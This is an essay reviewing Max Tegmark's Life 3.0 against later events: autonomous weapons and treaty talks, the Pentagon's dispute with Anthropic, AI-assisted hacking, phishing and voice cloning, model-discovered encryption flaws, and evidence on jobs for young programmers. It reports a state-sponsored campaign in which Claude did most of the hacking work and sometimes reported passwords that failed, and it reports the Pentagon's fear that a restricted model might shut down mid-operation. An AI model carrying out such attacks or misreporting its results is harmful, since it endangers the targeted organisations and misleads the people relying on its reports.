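Tegmark reported in 2017 that, according to defense officials around the world, every deployed weapon had a human in the loop except for simple booby traps such as land mines, but this was already untrue. Israel had developed the Harpy, a type of flying bomb called a loitering munition, decades earlier. An operator chooses an area and launches the Harpy, which then circles there, searching for enemy radar signals, and dives at the source without further human approval. Israel had sold it to several countries, including China. Tegmark's own account of the Vincennes also mentions Phalanx, a ship's gun system that automatically detects, tracks and attacks incoming threats.

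These weapons look for radars and missiles, which are much easier for a machine to recognize than a soldier or a civilian. The evidence on autonomous attacks against people is less clear:

- **Libya:** A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones and other loitering munitions against retreating troops the year before. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It didn't establish that they were in that mode at the time, or that one had killed anybody while choosing its own target.
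- **Ukraine:** Human pilots have flown most of the small attack drones by remote control. Because jamming often cuts the connection, engineers have added software that steers the drone over the last stretch toward a target that the pilot has already picked. This automates the flying but not the choice. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had also attacked targets on their own on a small scale, but that rests on the company's word.
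- **Gaza:** The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using the system as a list of confirmed targets. Lavender recommends targets and people attack them, so it isn't an autonomous weapon.

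The Gaza report is still the closest to Tegmark's point about the Vincennes. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved each strike but had almost no time to find reasons to doubt the machine. A treaty that required only a human in the loop would allow such strikes.

Tegmark's price forecast has held up well in one respect. He wrote that small killer drones, once mass-produced, would probably cost little more than a smartphone. Ukraine's basic attack drones have cost roughly $400 to $500 each, about the price of a mid-range phone, although some small loitering munitions made for Western armies cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the cheap drones need a pilot, while Tegmark was describing a drone that, given a photograph and an address, could find and kill the person without further help.

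### Treaty talks and American policy

Most governments now say they want rules for autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against it. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a similar resolution, but this time the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

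Binding rules on autonomous weapons could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a ban, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. The members told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

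Two of the countries Tegmark thought had the most to lose from an arms race have used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations, which counts against his argument from self-interest.

American policy has never required a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch. Officials and critics don't even agree on which weapons count as autonomous, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on September 30, 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. By December 2 an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing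 it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2015 letter expressed the hope that AI researchers would refuse to build weapons, as most chemists and biologists had. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic made a narrower refusal. It sold its Claude models for national security work, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

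Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute based on the court's opinion. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. On March 3 he declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon soon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

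Anthropic sued over Hegseth's use of two different laws against it, and the courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found the measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), and held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably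 agree to do so.

Both sides made arguments about reliability. Anthropic said that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Tegmark wanted people to be able to stop a machine from doing harm, but the military worried about a supplier having that power. Whatever the courts finally decide, a company's refusal can't replace a treaty, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

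### Cyberattacks

Tegmark notes that a country can use AI to attack an enemy without building any weapons of its own. He gives the early example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program tear themselves apart. Many people attribute it to the United States and Israel. The more a society automates its cars, power grids and banks, the more damage such an attack can do.

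Tegmark also imagined AI targeting ordinary people with phishing e-mails, which trick them into giving away private information. One might come from a friend's real account, written in the friend's style and full of personal details. Another might appear to come from a credit card company and be followed by a phone call from a friendly voice that nobody could recognize as artificial.

AI can now write effective phishing e-mails and clone voices convincingly. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test e-mails to 101 people. Messages that AI had researched and written without help got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The study was small and measured clicks rather than financial losses, but the AI did the work much more cheaply. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners mistook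 a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Criminals have also faked video calls. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent them about $25 million after a call with fake colleagues.

AI has also made hacking less dependent on people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. The company estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the passwords Claude reported finding sometimes didn't work.

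Defenders can use the same abilities. Tegmark mentioned Heartbleed, a simple bug that went unnoticed for two years in software that protects internet connections, and hoped that AI tools would catch such mistakes. In August 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $150 per task. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and it does not prevent scams that imitate a voice an employee trusts.

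The most serious discovery so far concerns encryption, which keeps messages and payments secret. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. In a December 2 notice quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, it found no immediate and widespread threat.

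These weaknesses are in the mathematics behind the encryption and have always existed, so formal verification of the software would not have caught them, unlike Heartbleed, which was a programming mistake. Fixing them means replacing the encryption method. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

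The people who found the weaknesses reported them, which helped. But defenders everywhere now have to replace the affected encryption before an attacker finds them too, and replacing it can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied to read later.

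## Jobs, inequality and career advice

Automation makes goods and services cheaper, but it can take away the jobs people rely on to pay for them. Tegmark begins with the happiest outcome, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then his colleague at MIT, calls "Digital Athens". Citizens of ancient Athens had time for politics, art and games mainly because slaves did much of the work. In Brynjolfsson's version, robots would do that work, so everyone could live like a citizen.

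A society could get there gradually if hourly pay kept rising, because people could then work a little less each year and still live better. From World War II until the mid-1970s, almost everyone's income in the United States rose. After that, Tegmark writes, the economy kept growing, but most of the gains went to the top 1% while the incomes of the poorest 90% stagnated. Economists dispute how much the top 1% gained relative to everyone else. Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimate that its share of income after taxes has hardly changed since the 1960s. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find a large rise, and reply that the lower estimate attributes too little untaxed income to the rich.

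### Three ways technology can widen inequality

Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, also at MIT, think the main cause of inequality is technology, rather than the globalization or tax cuts for the rich that people on the left often blame. They say technology increases inequality in three ways.

Technology favors educated workers, because the jobs it creates need more skill than the ones it replaces. *Life 3.0* reports that since the mid-1970s, pay had risen about 25% for people with graduate degrees and fallen 30% for the average high school dropout.

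It also shifts income from workers to owners. In 2014 Google, Apple and Facebook together had almost the same revenue as General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had in 1990, with a ninth of the employees and thirty times the stock market value. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because it leaves out the workers at other companies who assemble Apple's phones.

Finally, technology favors superstars. A digital copy costs almost nothing, so the best product can supply the whole market. Scott Cook made a billion dollars from the tax software TurboTax, but hardly anyone would pay for the tenth-best tax program. J. K. Rowling got much richer than Shakespeare because she could sell her stories to billions of people as books, films and games.

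### The career advice

Tegmark encouraged his own children to choose professions that machines were bad at. He suggested three questions to ask about a career:

1. Does it involve dealing with people and using social intelligence?
2. Does it call for creativity and clever solutions?
3. Does the work take place in an unpredictable environment?

Tegmark considered a job safer the more often the answer was yes. His safe bets included teachers, nurses, doctors, scientists, programmers, lawyers, artists and hairdressers. He thought jobs for telemarketers, cashiers and warehouse workers were already disappearing, and he expected those for drivers of trucks, buses and taxis to follow "soon". He expected the professions of paralegal, bookkeeper and tax accountant to survive, but with far fewer people employed in them.

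Tegmark thought writing, filmmaking and acting were risky for another reason, because people in these jobs would compete with others around the world and only a few superstars would do well. He didn't expect machines to compete seriously with them "anytime soon". Oddly, he considered artists a safe bet, though they, like writers, sell work that anyone can copy.

Tegmark also gave advice about which job to choose within a field. In medicine, he recommended being the doctor who orders the scan, talks to the patient and decides on the treatment, rather than the radiologist who analyzes the images and loses the job to IBM's Watson. In law, he recommended being the attorney in court rather than the paralegal who reads thousands of documents.

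### Are machines still bad at these things?

Machines have improved a lot at the first two. On social intelligence, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* describes how Kobi Hackenburg's team tested AI against professional canvassers and championship debaters, who were competing for £1,000 bonuses. The AI was reliably more persuasive, and about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. It won by giving more facts, faster than a person could. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, the advantage vanished. Persuading a stranger is only one social skill, and the result is little evidence of how well AI would calm a frightened patient or run a classroom.

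The evidence on creativity is stronger. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The disproof required the kind of clever solution that Tegmark hoped would keep scientists' jobs safe.

Unpredictable environments are still difficult for machines. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. But its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Machines can therefore do much more in unpredictable environments than they could in 2017.

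These results don't show what has happened to employment. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can take over one of them without eliminating the job. Suppose a tool lets a worker finish each case in 20% less time. If the lower cost leads customers to order 25% more cases, the employer needs the same number of workers as before, and if they order more than that, it needs to hire.

### Young programmers

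Programmers are the hardest test for Tegmark's list, because AI has become very good at writing code. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

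There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Total employment grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If those jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110, so the shortfall was 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

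Software developers fit this pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest ones for those slightly older, and growth for the rest. According to a newsletter by Yesha Sivan, the first version of the study found that the youngest group had shrunk by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. Firms in the sample were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but weren't dismissing more of them. The drop in hiring was mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

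Not everyone agrees that AI is the cause. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in each occupation would end up claiming benefits. In occupations exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and flattened out afterward. The risk also closely tracked interest rates, and after controlling for them, the researchers found that exposure to AI after the launch explained almost nothing more. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a gap that also opened before ChatGPT.

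The insurance records are a poor test of the payroll study, because people who never got a first job often can't claim benefits. The LinkedIn profiles are a better test, but their job data end in December 2024. The payroll gap kept growing after that, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed.

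Some other problems are harder to explain away. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be replacing the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also smaller in a national survey by the Census Bureau, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

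*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found a similar decline in other national data, but also found similar declines around earlier recessions. According to the dashboard, the declines before 2024 were mostly due to causes other than AI. The most likely explanation is that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom started the decline and AI has since added to it, but nobody has measured how much.

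A wider estimate has the same weakness. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if 2005 to 2019 growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, alongside interest rates and the end of the hiring boom. RAISE US also has partners in the industry it is assessing, including Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

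These findings expose a gap in Tegmark's advice to aim for the senior role in each field. Senior people have mostly kept their jobs, as he would have expected. But people usually become senior by doing junior work first, and employers now seem to be hiring fewer people to do it. The findings also raise doubts about whether technology will keep rewarding education. If AI is best at what colleges teach, a degree could lose value even while owners and superstars keep gaining.

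### Radiologists, drivers and creative workers

Like Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote off radiologists, saying in 2016 that AI would soon make them obsolete. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 and that demand was growing fast. The number practicing in the United States rose about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, and the number of training positions rose about 33% between 2010 and 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. IBM sold its Watson health business in 2022.

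Radiologists have kept their jobs even though AI reads images accurately, partly because demand for scans has grown so much. The number of scans has risen faster than the number of radiologists, according to the American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership*. AI tools also take work to use. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist, told Issue Number One (2026), a news site at the City University of New York, that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary ones, and that AI in health care was closer to that stage than to today's driverless cars. The tools could still reduce the number of radiologists later, but a student who avoided the field in 2017 because of Tegmark's warning would have missed a very well-paid career.

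His forecast for drivers was too early, at least for truck drivers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and about 2.2 million in 2024. The company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, but on a comparatively tiny scale. Taxi drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have more reason to worry. The consultancy McKinsey still expects jobs to decline in transportation, office support and retail (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*).

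Tegmark was most wrong about creative work, because machines began competing with writers and illustrators within about five years of the book. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, but data from the freelancing site Upwork also suggest that generative AI has reduced work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT came out, freelancers in writing and similar work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than those in less affected fields. These effects are early and fairly small, and the tools have become much better since. Hollywood's actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios must get their consent and pay them before using digital copies of them.

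Some of his other advice has worked better. Home health aides work with people, and every home is different, so the job passes two of his three tests for how hard a job is to automate. In the payroll data, employment has grown more for the youngest aides than for older ones. The pay is low, though, and Tegmark's tests don't take pay into account.

### Will people become unemployable?

Tegmark distinguishes job optimists, who expect better jobs to replace the automated ones in the longer run, from job pessimists, who expect many people to become unemployable. The optimists rely mainly on history, arguing that people have feared machines since the Luddites of the Industrial Revolution, but new jobs have always appeared.

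The pessimists answer that pay for a job depends on the cheapest person or machine that can do it, so as machines get cheaper, they will push pay down until people can't live on it. When machines replaced muscles, people moved into jobs that used their minds. If machines replace minds too, there may be no new jobs for people to move into. Some optimists suggest creative jobs, but pessimists see creativity as just another mental process that AI will master.

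Tegmark imagines two horses talking in 1900, an idea he takes from the economist Gregory Clark. One is worried about the automobile. The other says that steam engines and trains gave horses better work, and that new jobs will turn up again. The new jobs never came, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Economists often reply with the idea of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it makes sense to use them where their lead is largest and leave the rest to people, as long as there aren't enough machines to do it all. But people could still have work without earning a living wage. Horses could still pull carts in 1930, but their work was often worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares in companies and vote for pensions, so they could do badly as workers and still live well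 if they owned or taxed the machines.

So far, there is little sign of the falling pay the pessimists predict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had changed by similar amounts in jobs more and less exposed to AI, even among young workers. That could change, since employers are often slow to cut wages. The data also leave out bonuses and stock.

Pessimists also doubt that technology creates many new occupations. Tegmark sorted the jobs of 149 million Americans in 2015 into the government's 535 categories and ranked the categories by size. The largest occupation created by computers was software developer, which ranked twenty-first and made up less than 1% of all jobs. David Autor and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that hadn't existed in 1940, which seems to contradict the pessimists' view.

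Both can be right because they count different things. Autor's team compared old and new editions of the Census Bureau's list of job titles, which is much more detailed than Tegmark's categories. A wind turbine technician or a mental-health counselor can be new on that list but belong to a broad category that has existed for generations. Tegmark was also looking for occupations that computers had created, while Autor's team counted new work of any origin. His chart therefore doesn't show a lot of new work, though some new titles are only specialized versions of old jobs.

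The optimists can take comfort from the 60% figure, but Autor's team also found that automation had reduced demand for workers faster in the past four decades than before, while technologies that assist workers had not raised it any faster.

Tegmark concludes that, if AI keeps improving, optimists about jobs may be right in the short term and pessimists in the long term. The short-term prediction has held up so far. McKinsey estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupations, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

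### Income and purpose without jobs

Tegmark doesn't think the end of jobs has to be bad. People want jobs for income and purpose, and a rich enough society could provide both in other ways. He points out that the number of horses has more than tripled since 1960 because people like having them around.

The simplest way to provide income is a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Tegmark argues that if machines could produce everything at minimal cost, fairly modest taxes would pay for it. Today the taxes would have to be large, because giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spends.

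The nonprofit OpenResearch tested payments of that size. For three years, starting in 2020, it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others for comparison. Those who got the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less on average and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They felt less stressed at first, but this faded after the first year. The trial suggests that most people wouldn't stop working if they got such payments. It can't show how people would live in Tegmark's jobless future, because participants could still earn wages on top of the payments.

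Governments could also provide free services, which lower the cost of living and create jobs. Tegmark suggests they could pay people to look after children and the elderly even if robots could do it better. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, now similarly wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He puts full employment ahead of cash payments.

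Sharing the wealth is more a political problem than a technical one, and Tegmark admits that people may not share it even if they can. In the 2022 podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he said that sharing doesn't happen by default and warned that whoever controlled the best AI could gain enormous power. If machines did all the work, workers could no longer pressure the powerful by going on strike, so it would be safer to settle how to share the wealth before that happens.

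Purpose may be harder to provide than money. Jobs can give people friends, self-respect and a feeling that others need them. Tegmark thinks families, clubs, sports, religious groups and political movements can do the same. A 2012 review of studies, which he cites, found that unemployment tends to harm well-being in the long run, while retirement has mixed effects. Neither group has a job, so the difference suggests that much depends on whether people chose to stop working, can afford to, and keep the respect of others. This supports his view, but retirees stop after decades of work, and a generation that never had jobs might feel differently.

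By 2022 Tegmark was talking about AI that could "just do all our jobs", in which case his three questions can't help anyone find a safe career. He said that when students ask him for career advice, he starts by asking what future they are excited about.
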